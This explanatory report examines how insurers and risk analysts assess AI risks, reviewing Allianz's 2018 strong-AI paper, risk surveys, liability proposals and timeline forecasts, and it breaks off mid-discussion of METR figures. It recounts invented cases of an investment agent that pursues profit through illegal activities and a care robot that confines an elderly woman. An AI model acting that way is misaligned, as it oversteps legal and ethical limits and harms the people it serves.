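# How insurers and risk analysts assess the long-term risks of advanced ("strong") AI

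## How do insurers judge a risk that has caused few losses so far?

Insurers normally use past claims to price a risk. An emerging risk is a new or changing one that could cause large losses but has too short a history for insurers to price it this way. They have to assess it by other means. Insurers and the organisations that advise and study them regularly publish assessments of emerging risks, and artificial intelligence has appeared in these for years. In 2018, the German insurer Allianz even described the risks of "strong" AI, meaning AI that can solve unfamiliar problems as flexibly as a person.

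"Emerging" describes the state of knowledge about a risk more than its size. In *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results*, Bean and Hall (2026) report that climate risks have slipped down the rankings in a long-running survey of actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices and reserves. They attribute this to insurers' improved ability to measure climate risks and manage them as part of their core business. A risk can therefore leave the list while it is getting worse. The reinsurer Swiss Re, in its annual report for 2025, describes emerging risks as highly uncertain in both their timing and the amount of damage they will do.

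### Who writes the assessments

Insurers write risk reports partly to decide what to sell and partly to show clients that they know their business. Allianz Commercial, the arm of Allianz that insures companies, publishes a yearly Risk Barometer of corporate worries. Its 2026 ranking is based on responses from 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers and include Swiss Re and Munich Re among the largest, worry more specifically about a single event that hits many of their clients at once.

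The broker Aon has drawn up a grid of AI losses, which *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reproduces in adapted form. It sets 14 kinds of loss, from defamation to product recall, against eight types of policy and marks whether cover is available, limited or excluded. Buyers can learn a lot from it, but a broker could offer to fill any gap it shows, and brokers earn money when buyers take the cover they arrange.

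Several bodies work for the industry as a whole. Jia and colleagues wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies. The CRO Forum brings together the industry's professional risk managers. The Society of Actuaries and the Casualty Actuarial Society, two North American professional bodies, run the survey that Bean and Hall describe. Supervisors, whose job is to make sure insurers can pay what they owe, look at the industry's own weak points. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) made the effect of AI and other technology on insurers' cyber resilience one of the three main themes of its *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid year update* (2026).

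The World Economic Forum surveys experts every year for its *Global Risks Report*, which covers harm to countries and economies, whether or not it is insured. Policy institutes such as RAND write mostly for governments and address questions that no single insurer needs to answer, such as who should pay for a loss too large for the insurance market to cover.

### Pricing from past claims

For a familiar risk the arithmetic is short. An insurer estimates how often a loss will happen (the frequency) and what an average loss will cost (the severity), multiplies the two, and adds its expenses and a margin for the chance that the estimate is wrong:

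premium = frequency × severity + expenses + margin

An insurer that covers 10,000 small workshops against fire might record about 20 fires a year, a frequency of 0.2%, with an average cost of $150,000 per fire. The expected loss is 0.002 × $150,000, or $300 per workshop per year. Adding $90 for expenses and a $60 margin brings the premium to $450.

Without records, the insurer's experts may only be able to place the frequency of fires somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50 a year. The expected loss then lies anywhere from $30 to $3,000, and a $60 margin is no protection against that range. A short run without losses helps less than one might think. If the true frequency were 0.3%, 1,000 workshops would still have about a one in twenty chance of going a whole year without a fire. So after such a year, the insurer can rule out only frequencies above 0.3% at the usual 95% standard of confidence,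 and at 0.3% the expected loss alone is $450, the entire premium. Even this assumes that the insurer knows what a fire costs and that fires at different workshops are independent.

A record of losses is harder to build for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, in a contribution to the report by Jia and colleagues, points out that models change as they learn, so it is hard to say when an underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure, and on what terms) should assess one. Information about failures also tends to stay inside the companies where they happen. Insurers can work around the shortage of claims by testing the product. Munich Re, for example, uses a model's error rate to help set the price of its aiSure cover. Testing is a sensible substitute when the model has a defined task and someone can count its mistakes, but it would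 help much less with a system whose tasks nobody can list beforehand.

Insurers also charge more when they are unsure how likely a loss is. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices when the probability of a breakdown was ambiguous than when it was well specified. Some of that surcharge is easy to defend, because the same mistaken estimate could apply to every machine. But the actuaries' prices also departed from expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice under risk, when the risks were perfectly correlated. In that case either every machine fails or none does, so the whole warranty programme is a single gamble, and under the theory only the average of the possible probabilities should matter. A high quote for AI cover,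 or a refusal to quote, is therefore weak evidence that the insurer believes the danger is large, since it may mainly reflect how little the insurer knows.

### The conditions of insurability

Jia and colleagues use a checklist that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. It has nine criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by accident, with a pattern the insurer can identify. |
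| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case. |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate in size. |
| Frequency | Losses are common enough, in a large enough pool of similar risks, to estimate. |
| Information | The buyer does not know far more about the risk than the insurer does. |
| Premium | The price covers expected losses and costs, and buyers can afford it. |
| Limits | The most the insurer will pay is enough to be worth buying. |
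| Public policy | The cover fits society's values. |
| Law | The cover is legal. |

Several of these conditions depend on another, that losses should be largely independent of one another. If 20 of 10,000 workshops burn in separate fires each year, an insurer's claims are steady. If instead all 10,000 burn in one year out of 500, the expected loss is the same, $300 per workshop a year, but the insurer faces $1.5 billion in claims at once.

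When Jia and colleagues apply the list to generative AI, all the worst marks are for actuarial criteria, which are the first five rows of the table. They rate older, narrower AI as fairly insurable because it works within set parameters and its failures are easier to predict. They also call the exercise inherently subjective, and a reader could indeed change several of the marks without contradicting any evidence.

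Insurers will usually sell some cover for a risk that fails a criterion. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered only a narrow set of problems with online content or software and had very low limits. Insurers widened the cover as they gained experience. Jia and colleagues expect generative AI to follow a similar path.

### What insurers use in place of claims data

Insurers and risk analysts repeatedly use horizon scanning, expert surveys, scenarios and stress tests. Scanning and surveys produce ratings and rankings, while scenarios and stress tests can estimate losses in money.

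Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of trouble. Swiss Re's version is SONAR, short for Systematic Observation of Notions Associated with Risk. According to Swiss Re's *Emerging risks*, SONAR starts with an internal social media channel where employees post and discuss possible problems. Specialists periodically sort these notions into clusters and judge how each could affect the company's business. They add early signals from outside sources, then investigate selected topics and review them internally. The contributors include underwriters and client managers, who may hear of a new kind of loss well before it shows up in statistics.

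Swiss Re has published results from SONAR, its emerging-risk assessment, since 2013. For *SONAR 2025* (2025), it chose eight emerging risks, including extreme heat and ultra-processed food, with advice from outside scientists, clients and other insurers. It rated each risk's impact as high, medium or low, classified the risk as short-term or medium-term, and scored its likely effect on areas of the company's business from 0 to 4. Swiss Re rated deepfakes and disinformation as short-term and high-impact because they make insurance fraud easier. It rated workforce gaps, which AI contributes to by changing the skills employers need, as medium-term and medium-impact.

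None of the eight entries is about AI in general, which may be because Swiss Re repeats a risk from an earlier year only if something significant has changed. It had already given high ratings to the hacking of AI systems in 2023 and to the unintended effects of AI on existing policies in 2024. Swiss Re also warns on its *SONAR* web page that the published themes do not cover all emerging risks, even Swiss Re's own. In June 2026 that page still listed the 2025 edition as the newest, and there has been no sign of a 2026 edition since.

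A scan can identify a technology early without showing how widely it will be used. The drone figures in *SONAR 2025* are an example. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration expected about 7,500 small unmanned aircraft in American airspace within five years. By 2023 Americans had registered 1.76 million for recreation and 361,000 for commercial use. The 2023 figures come five years after the forecast period ended, so the comparison is slightly unfair, but the extra time does not explain an error of that size.

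Expert surveys use the opinions of risk professionals in place of the missing loss record. Bean and Hall conducted one in January 2026. From a list of 17 risks, more than 100 senior figures, including chief risk officers and chief actuaries, chose the one they expected to affect their own organisation most in 2026 and the one they expected to do so three or more years ahead. They also chose the combination of risks they thought would matter most over the long term. Including the wider membership of the two societies, the survey received over 350 responses.

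The results depend heavily on the wording and on who answers. Bean and Hall define AI risk as loss from any intended or unintended bad consequence of advances in AI, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so a respondent worried about a chatbot's mistakes and one worried about mass unemployment would choose the same answer. Results also differ by employer, with 35% of consultants choosing AI as the top risk for 2026, compared with 8% of the senior group as a whole. The published percentages fit a group of about 17 consultants, so the 35% would be six people. The question is also about impact on the respondent's own organisation, so the answers don't give a probability that could be used to set a premium.

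In scenario modelling, an insurer imagines an event and works out who would suffer a loss, which of its policies would pay, and what the total would be. The insurer does not have to estimate how likely the event is, so it can use scenarios for events that have never happened. For the same reason, a frightening scenario is not evidence that the event will occur. Jia and colleagues urge insurers to start with scenario modelling and pilot products instead of waiting for perfect data.

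Stress tests estimate the loss from a severe scenario and compare it with the insurer's capital. Swiss Re's annual report gives several such losses for a "200-year return period", meaning a loss with a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded in any one year. For 2026 the figures are about $7.6 billion for an Atlantic hurricane, $4.9 billion for a Californian earthquake and $3.6 billion for a lethal pandemic. Records of pandemic claims are too short to show a 1-in-200-year loss directly, so that figure has to come from a model, but the model can at least draw on past epidemics and death rates. AI is not among these peak scenarios, and the report discusses emerging risks without giving dollar figures.

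### Why the date of a claim matters

Most business insurance runs for one year, and at renewal the insurer can raise the price, add an exclusion or decline to continue. When damage is apparent at once, as with a fire, the insurer therefore doesn't need to charge today for a danger it expects in ten years, as long as it notices the danger before it arrives.

Liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder has harmed someone else, is harder to price because the claim may arrive long after the harm. Suppose a hospital relies on a faulty diagnostic model in 2026, and an injured patient finds out and sues in 2031. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, so the 2026 insurer pays, at a price it set five years before anyone knew of the fault. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy period, so the 2031 insurer pays if its policy reaches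 back far enough. That insurer has had five years of news to help it set a price. If it has excluded AI in the meantime, the hospital may have no cover. The Chinese insurer PICC has chosen the claims-made form for its pilot cover for generative AI, which requires someone to file a formal claim within the policy period.

The law can also change between the sale of a policy and a claim on it. Swiss Re attributes 57% of the past decade's growth in US liability claims to "social inflation", its name for everything beyond ordinary economic causes that makes claims larger, such as bigger jury awards and outside investors who fund lawsuits. Social inflation most affects the types of insurance with the longest delays. The company adds that Europe's new Product Liability Directive makes mass litigation easier by changing the burden of proof in complex digital and AI cases. Scientific advances can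 also expose insurers to new claims on old policies. *SONAR 2025* includes plastics as a possible source of a new wave of litigation because researchers are getting better at tracing illness to particular causes. A causal link established in the 2030s could lead to claims on policies sold decades earlier.

This makes it hard for an insurer to know when to act, as Swiss Re explains. Pricing in or excluding a new risk too early leaves clients without adequate protection, but an insurer that waits too long may already have taken on large potential losses, which it cannot undo at the next renewal under occurrence policies.

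## What did Allianz say about "strong" AI in 2018?

Allianz examined strong AI in March 2018, when no such system existed, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper was published by its corporate insurance arm, Allianz Global Corporate & Specialty (now part of Allianz Commercial). More than three quarters of the Fortune Global 500 were then clients of the arm, and they were starting to worry about AI. In that year's Risk Barometer, 1,911 risk experts ranked AI and other new technologies seventh among business risks, ahead of climate change and political risk.

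Allianz's 2018 report is closer to a horizon scan than to a scenario model. It contains no claims data on AI and no probability estimates for any harm. Most of its figures come from other sources, such as Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which estimated the cost of a global cyberattack at $50 billion.

### Two definitions

Allianz gives two inconsistent definitions of strong AI. A box describes it as "a machine with consciousness, sentience and mind", or as artificial general intelligence that approaches human abilities. According to the main text on the same page, a strong AI need not experience itself or its surroundings as a person does, but it has to generalise, form new concepts and solve unfamiliar problems with at least the skill and flexibility of a human.

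The box's definition is closer to the original meaning of "strong AI", a term the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. The second definition is the useful one for an insurer. If a care robot breaks a patient's hip, the claim costs the same whether or not the robot felt anything. An underwriter can also test whether a system copes with unfamiliar problems, but has no test for sentience.

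Allianz described weak AI as showing human-like ability only within a limited area, such as driving, solving a puzzle or making a diagnosis. Its example was its customer service chatbot, Allie. Allianz explained the difference between weak and strong AI by how each learns. A weak system's ability grows in proportion to the data it has absorbed, whereas a person can learn a new idea from few or no examples by connecting it to concepts they already hold, such as "risk" or "fairness". Allianz expected strong AI to reach the market around 2040.

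In *Taking control*, a report produced with the University of Surrey, Lloyd's (2019) said that AI becomes strong as it learns from more data and starts to solve problems it has never seen. Allianz, by contrast, treats more data as the mark of weak AI. Later developments fit the Lloyd's view better. Developers trained large language models on ever more text, and a single model can now write software, draft a contract and solve unfamiliar mathematics problems. Lloyd's also described strong AI that reasons beyond human capacity as science fiction, but its longer-term outlook included a shift to strong AI indistinguishable from human intelligence. These two statements are consistent only because "strong" means surpassing people in the first and equalling them in the second.

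Allianz does not keep to its own distinction either. It presents its lists of impacts and concerns as being about strong AI, but most of the examples are weak AI under either definition, such as driverless cars, chatbots that push political messages, and software that reads medical records. Many of its warnings could therefore come true even if strong AI is never developed.

### Six fields of impact

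For each of six fields, Allianz names what society stands to gain and to lose:

| Field | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Higher productivity; relief from shortages of skilled people | Wider income gaps; monopolies |
| Politics | Checks on politicians' agendas and credibility | Propaganda tailored to each citizen; use by totalitarian regimes |
| Mobility | Safer roads through autonomous driving | Cyberattacks on vehicles; disputes over who pays after an accident |
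| Health | Less disease through DNA sequencing; medical advice anywhere | Psychological distress; manipulation of elderly people and children in care |
| Security and defence | Earlier detection of terrorist threats | Catastrophe from autonomous weapons with dangerous targets |
| Environment | Lower energy use; faster solutions to global warming | Uncontrolled production of toxic nanoparticles |

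The economic passage, the most detailed, cites a forecast by the construction firm Mace that machines could replace workers in 600,000 of Britain's 2.2 million construction jobs by 2040. Allianz suggests that governments might respond with a universal basic income, a fixed payment to every citizen, or with a tax on robots. If governments do too little, Allianz expects income protection insurance to expand to cover some unemployment caused by automation. It also warns that if machines become better than people at surgery or law-making, fewer people will practise those skills, and society may gradually lose them.

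Many of the benefits Allianz describes are very large. It writes that DNA sequencing combined with data analysis "will allow" the eradication of many incurable diseases, including cancer, and it repeats a McKinsey forecast that AI will cut road accidents by 90%. These benefits are as speculative as the harms, including the nanoparticle scenario, and Allianz examines neither closely.

### Five areas of concern

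Allianz introduces its concerns with two chatbot cases. Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, picked up racist and sexist language from users, and its account was shut down the same day. In a Facebook experiment, two chatbots supposedly invented their own language. Allianz takes both cases as signs that developers cannot predict every bad effect of what they build. It connects them to what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the value alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system goals and values that match those of people.

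It then divides the problem into five areas: *software accessibility* (who may see and use the code), *safety* (whether a system will behave in the world as it did in tests), *accountability* (whether a person can reconstruct and check how the system reached a decision), *liability* (who pays for damage) and *ethics* (what a system should do when people have no agreed rule).

The accountability section is mostly about bias. AI systems learn from data that people produce, and those data carry people's prejudices, which Allianz warns the systems tend to amplify. Allianz proposes transparency as the remedy and says it would ensure an unbiased outcome. That claim is too strong, because seeing a bias does not remove it. For example, Lloyd's describes a recruitment tool Amazon was testing that had learned from ten years of applications, many of them from men, and had come to prefer male candidates.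 Although Amazon could see the problem, Lloyd's describes the tool as unusable.

Allianz illustrates the ethical problem with a driverless car that must either run over three pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger. It says a human driver would usually save himself, but a manufacturer could program the car to save the pedestrians, so passengers may need insurance against a car that works as designed. Allianz adds that if engineers could write accurate rules for every situation and cars followed them, nothing would be unpredictable and no one would need insurance. This overlooks accidents caused by burst tyres, failed sensors and other drivers.

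A final table lists the six fields as rows and the five concerns as columns. Exclamation marks in each row show the two concerns that Allianz considers most relevant to that field. The table can help a manager decide what to ask about first within one field, but it can't help anyone compare fields, because every field gets two marks, whether it is autonomous weapons or energy management. The marks also don't show how likely a harm is or what it would cost. Swiss Re's scores from 0 to 4 are crude, but they allow readers to rank one risk above another.

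### The investment agent and the care robot

The most useful pages of the 2018 report are two short invented cases.

In the first, a developer builds an AI agent to manage a portfolio. Its goal is to make as much profit as possible from assets within a given category of investment risk. In formal terms, the agent looks through a set *A* of possible investments and solves:

maximise expected profit(*a*) over all *a* in *A*, subject to risk(*a*) ≤ *r*

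During testing, *A* contains only a few assets that the developers chose in advance, all of them legal, and the agent works as specified. In the real world, *A* contains everything that money can buy. The agent then finds it can earn the most by first putting its capital into illegal activities. It is still working as specified, because its goal did not require it to obey the law. The tests could not expose this omission because they included no illegal options.

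The developers could add a rule against crime, but that would fix only the omission they now know about. An insurer that based its price on a thousand trials without incident, all using the developers' list of assets, would have learned almost nothing about how the agent would behave with assets not on the list.

The second case, on ethics, is about a robot that looks after an elderly woman with Parkinson's disease. Its task is to maximise her well-being. It watches over her constantly and keeps her away from anything that might injure her. To reduce the risk of falls, it starts to control when she can leave her apartment. She has fewer injuries and her physical condition does not get worse, but she sees fewer people and becomes depressed. Allianz comments that the robot has no bad intentions, but its range of goals was too narrow.

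Well-being is harder to measure than falls, so in practice the robot tries to prevent falls. Unlike the investment agent, it can go wrong without discovering anything surprising, since a person who stays indoors is obviously less likely to fall in the street. Its designers gave it no reason to take the harm of her isolation into account. A system much less capable than strong AI could make this mistake.

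Allianz files one case under safety and the other under ethics, but both are failures to specify a goal. Both are awkward to insure because the machine causes the loss by pursuing the goal it was given, and every copy with the same goal would tend to harm its own patient or portfolio in the same way.

Allianz proposes remedies for both safety and ethical problems. For safety, it wants developers to test systems in conditions close to the real world, and it warns that they are tempted to cut such testing short in the race to market. In a press release for the report, Allianz (2018) adds that this could lead to more defective products and recalls. For ethics, it suggests letting an agent observe how people behave and act accordingly, but notes that those people have prejudices too.

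### Should the code be open?

Allianz gives arguments for and against publishing AI code. It says that software is AI's key component and that almost anyone can obtain it, because AI development does not generally need huge sums of money. It argues that openness therefore raises the risk of misuse, above all in cyber security, defence and medicine, and that keeping code closed may stop people with harmful intentions from obtaining strong AI.

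Allianz argues that open code makes it less likely that a small group of companies will control AI and cause harm by mistake. Outsiders can inspect open code, and Allianz specifically mentions insurers, who could use audits and risk analysis to limit harm. If code is closed and the first company to build strong AI builds a harmful one, everyone else may be too far behind to develop a defence. Allianz also lists the later arrival of strong AI as a disadvantage of closed code, but this is a disadvantage only for someone who expects the benefits to outweigh the dangers.

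Inspection is also less reliable than the argument assumes. Lloyd's points to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source security software OpenSSL. Anyone could have read the faulty code, yet the flaw went undetected until a researcher noticed its effects. Modern AI is even harder to inspect, because much of a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which an auditor can't read like a program.

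The premise about money is now only partly true. Few companies can now afford the computing power to train a leading model, so control is more concentrated than Allianz's description of widely accessible software suggests. But once a developer publishes a finished model, other people can run and alter it for far less money, and Allianz's worry about misuse applies in full.

### Certification and limited liability

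Allianz's most concrete proposal responds to a gap it sees in the law. A manufacturer is generally liable for damage from a defect in design or manufacture. But an AI agent may cause damage through its own interpretation of a situation, without any identifiable defect. The agent cannot be liable because the law does not treat it as a person, and Allianz concludes that no one would be explicitly liable under the law of 2018. The company thinks leaving such cases to the courts would be expensive and inefficient if they became common.

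Allianz's solution is an expert agency that could certify AI products as safe. Designers, manufacturers and sellers of certified products would face limited liability, while sellers of uncertified products would face strict joint and several liability. Allianz took the plan almost word for word from the lawyer Matthew Scherer and gives it in two sentences. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) explains how it would work.

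"Limited" liability means that a victim can win only by proving negligence, but the amount is not capped. Suppose that a hospital uses an AI system to set drug doses and the system causes a patient $2 million of harm. If the system is uncertified, the patient can claim the whole $2 million from any one of the developer, the distributor, the seller or the hospital without proving negligence, and whoever pays must then pursue the others for their shares. If the system is certified, she has to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If she wins but all the companies involved are insolvent, a public fund run by the agency would pay what they could not.

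To obtain a certificate, a developer would hand over the full source code and its test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, because Scherer thought an outright ban would stifle innovation. He relied instead on the threat of strict liability to push developers towards certification. Research that followed the agency's testing rules would be exempt from strict liability.

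Insurers could welcome an agency's test results, which would provide some of the information they lack when pricing AI. Strict joint liability is less attractive to them, because a victim will usually pursue the defendant with the most money, and Allianz insured many of the world's largest companies. When Michael Bruch, its head of emerging trends, described the idea in Allianz's press release, he mentioned limited liability for designers, manufacturers and sellers but left out the strict liability for everyone else. Without that strict liability, companies have much less reason to seek a certificate.

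The plan also fails to close the gap that Allianz describes. The hard cases are those in which an AI system does harm even though nobody built it carelessly. If the agency had certified the investment agent after its clean tests, for example, a victim might be unable to prove negligence and would then get nothing. Scherer's fund would not help, since it pays only people who have already won a case.

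Scherer presented his plan as the start of a conversation and listed alternatives. One was to require manufacturers and operators to buy insurance, so that premiums would reflect the danger of each system. Another was to ban sales without prior approval, as the United States does with drugs, which he thought might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk. Allianz took up neither idea for AI in general. It expected compulsory insurance to expand only for cars, so that a motor policy would also cover faults in a vehicle that was driving itself.

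### The 2018 claims in 2026

Allianz was right that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and better targeted. It also predicted that attackers would use AI to manipulate people psychologically into giving up confidential information. Allianz's 2026 article *AI Risk* describes AI as making fraud more effective, including forged business emails and voice-cloning attacks. The evidence from insurance claims is weaker, however. Allianz assumes that criminals increasingly use AI to write malware and phishing messages, but it often can't prove this for a particular attack.

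Allianz's 2018 warning about repeated errors has also held up, with one change. The company had imagined a programming mistake or hack spreading to many machines, or one machine repeating the same mistake, and an engineer could in principle fix either problem. By 2026 it regarded errors as normal even in well-designed AI systems. A clerk who misreads one form in a thousand may make a mistake every few days, while a model with the same error rate that handles 500,000 forms a day makes 500 mistakes daily. In a November 2026 press release (LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz*, 2026), Allianz Commercial added that many AI systems share the same language models, training data and cloud infrastructure, so a single fault can reach many companies.

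That is good evidence for the mechanism, but not yet for large losses. According to the same press release, AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers on current claims data. True losses from AI must be higher than the data show, by an unknown amount, because insurers often file them under cyber, product liability or another existing heading. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that most insurers are not yet set up to track them.

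Liability remains as unsettled as Allianz feared. Allianz expected more claims against manufacturers and software suppliers as driving became automated, and LiveNews.co.nz lists accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems in vehicles among the claims the insurer is now following. Experts still disagree about the basic liability rule for AI in general. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers of the most advanced systems to face strict liability, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers do. A proposal described by MeriTalk is closer to Allianz's. It would let developers choose to have a system certified and then use the certificate in court as evidence that they had taken care. The NTIA, a US government agency that has studied AI accountability, treats legal safe harbours of this kind as an option that needs more examination.

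In 2019, Lloyd's also described the liability gap and wrote that an AI system's decisions follow from its "interpretation of reality". Several passages in the two reports are so alike that their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lloyd's went further in working out which policies would pay, naming medical malpractice, product recall and political risk among others. It also warned that realistic fake audio and video would help fraudsters, which Allianz had not foreseen in 2018. Neither foresaw the lawsuits over AI washing, in which investors accuse executives of exaggerating what their company does with AI. These are among the clearest AI claims insurers now see.

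The argument about nanobots looks much weaker. Allianz argued that AI is a key component of nanobots, which could invisibly set off chemical reactions that produce toxic and possibly lethal particles. Its source was a 2008 article on nanotechnology. Scientific American's *Nano-Risks* describes the real concern behind the argument, which is that ordinary materials can become harmful as particles small enough to enter the lungs and liver. But that is a problem of testing new materials and doesn't involve AI. Allianz never explains how AI would turn it into uncontrolled production, and its 2026 article doesn't mention nanobots. The 2018 table also lists energy only as something AI saves. It omits the electricity AI consumes, which is now a far more familiar environmental complaint.

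The Facebook story was already doubtful when Allianz repeated it. Allianz cites a *Daily Mail* article of 31 July 2017, but The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) dismissed the scare the next day, more than seven months before the Allianz report came out. In *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn (2026) explains that researchers had trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls, and the bots drifted into a shorthand in which repeating a word could stand for a quantity. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, not out of fear, and the work continued.

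The true version would have been a better example for Allianz. The bots stopped using English because they had an incentive to reach deals and none to keep using it. Their behavior is a small, harmless and real case of the fault that Allianz illustrated with two hypothetical systems, the investment agent and the care robot.

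## Are the risks near or far?

Allianz Global Corporate & Specialty wrote in 2018 that the risks and benefits of strong AI could appear in the short or the long term, depending on how long such systems took to reach real use. The pace in each field would depend on how much went into research and development there. This claim is hard to disprove, but it is useful to insurers because it means strong AI would arrive at different times in different fields. A hospital and a shipping company may start to rely on it years apart, and an insurer's exposure to each client grows as that client's reliance grows.

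The claim leaves out harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. An AI developer can use a new system internally long before any customer does, and a theft or an accident could happen there during that time. Otherwise, deployment lags well behind invention, as Allianz assumed. In its article on AI for the 2026 Risk Barometer, Allianz (2026) writes that most organisations are still running pilots or experiments, and only a small group uses AI across the whole business.

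### Where "around 2040" came from

The 2018 report gives one date for strong AI, "around 2040", and cites in a footnote a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They collected the answers in 2012 and 2013, about five years before the report. They asked 170 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist, not that it would be on sale. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

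The typical respondent gave even odds that a system able to learn most jobs would exist by 2040. Allianz restated this as strong AI agents "are expected on the market around 2040", which removes the uncertainty and says the systems will be on sale, not just exist. Allianz also defines strong AI differently, requiring the ability to form new concepts, which a system could lack and still learn to do most jobs.

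The early date is the omission that should have mattered most to an insurer, because anyone who read only "2040" would have put the matter off for two decades. A 10% chance by 2022 was a 10% chance within four years of the Allianz report, or roughly 2.6% a year. Swiss Re calculates what it would lose in events with a yearly chance of just 0.5%. The comparison is inexact because the arrival of strong AI is not itself a loss.

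The wording of the question may also have shaped the date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the answers varied greatly with the form of the question. Some respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a fixed year, and others for the year when it would reach a fixed probability, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents were. The median date for human-level AI in the 2023 survey was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

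### What the risk surveys rank

In the yearly surveys that insurers run or read, respondents choose or score risks over a stated period rather than give a date, and AI's rank varies widely. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth for 2026, 30th for 2028 and fifth for 2036. In the Risk Barometer that Allianz (2026) published the same month, AI came second for the year ahead, up from tenth. In the *Future Risks Report* (2025), which the French insurer AXA commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos, "AI and big data" came fourth among experts. In Bean and Hall's *19th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks* (2026), which surveyed senior figures in North American insurance and finance, financial volatility and geoeconomic shifts led for 2026, while AI led for three or more years ahead.

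| Survey | Who answered | What they chose | Period | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | 3,338 customers, brokers and risk specialists | Up to three risks to companies | Year ahead | 2nd |
| World Economic Forum | Experts from several sectors | One top risk for 2026; severity scores after that | 2026, 2028, 2036 | 8th, 30th, 5th |
| AXA | 3,595 experts, 82% of them AXA staff | Top five of 25 risks, by impact | Five to ten years | 4th |
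| Bean and Hall | More than 100 senior figures | One top risk to their own organisation | 2026; three or more years | Behind financial and geoeconomic risks; 1st |

The World Economic Forum has the strangest sequence, with AI ranked eighth for 2026, 30th for 2028 and fifth for the last date. Most of the drop probably comes from a change of method. For 2026 the Forum counted how many respondents chose each risk as the top one, and 4% was enough to put AI eighth. For the later dates it used severity scores, which would rank a risk low if a few respondents were alarmed by it but the rest were fairly calm. The climb from 30th to fifth is a fairer comparison because both ranks are based on severity, and AI had one of the largest increases in severity between those two dates.

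The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low ranking for 2028. Respondents may see AI risks as still distant, or they may count them under other headings, such as war or misinformation. An insurer can wait if AI harms are distant, but if respondents counted them under other headings, it can expect AI-related losses soon within those categories. Misinformation ranked second for 2028 and cyber insecurity sixth, which gives the second explanation some support.

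"AI" also covers different things in different surveys. Allianz gives implementation problems, liability and misinformation as examples of its category, and its respondents worried about failed systems that interrupt business, breaches of new rules and damage to a brand. All of these can come from software that a company has already installed, so respondents could rank AI second for the year ahead and still believe that strong AI is decades away. AXA's list has separate entries for smart and autonomous systems, ethical risks of technology, disruptive technologies and the future of work, so a respondent who feared that robots would replace workers could choose among several of them. A single combined entry might well have ranked above fourth.

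The results also depend on who is surveyed. AXA's "experts" included all staff who answered, not only those with expertise in a specific area. They ranked AI second in Africa but fifth in Europe. AI came seventh in AXA's separate survey of the general public.

Finally, a risk's rank depends on the other risks in the list. Natural catastrophes slipped to fifth in the latest Risk Barometer partly because 2025 had a quieter hurricane season, according to Allianz, and a fall like that can move other risks up the list even if nothing about them has changed. AI fell from 11th in 2021 to 14th in 2023, in the first edition after the launch of ChatGPT, and took three more years to reach second place. AI systems became more capable throughout that period, so the rankings seem to have followed the spread of AI through ordinary businesses, with a delay.

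None of these surveys included a question about strong AI, so their results can't confirm or refute Allianz's date. AXA's respondents answered in May and June 2025, Allianz's in October and November 2025, and Bean and Hall's in January 2026, all before professional AI forecasters made their largest revision.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They work for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Their milestone is the point when an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 date assumes that nobody substantially slows development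 on purpose. An insurer can't assume this, so it should use a somewhat lower probability.

Their main evidence is a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It measured progress with an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, or roughly 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guessed that about 80% of the current extra speed came from AI itself. From these figures Lifland and colleagues derive a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7, which is close to the result of a simple sum:

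1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Both inputs are uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain. METR acknowledged that the 80% was a guess. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence.

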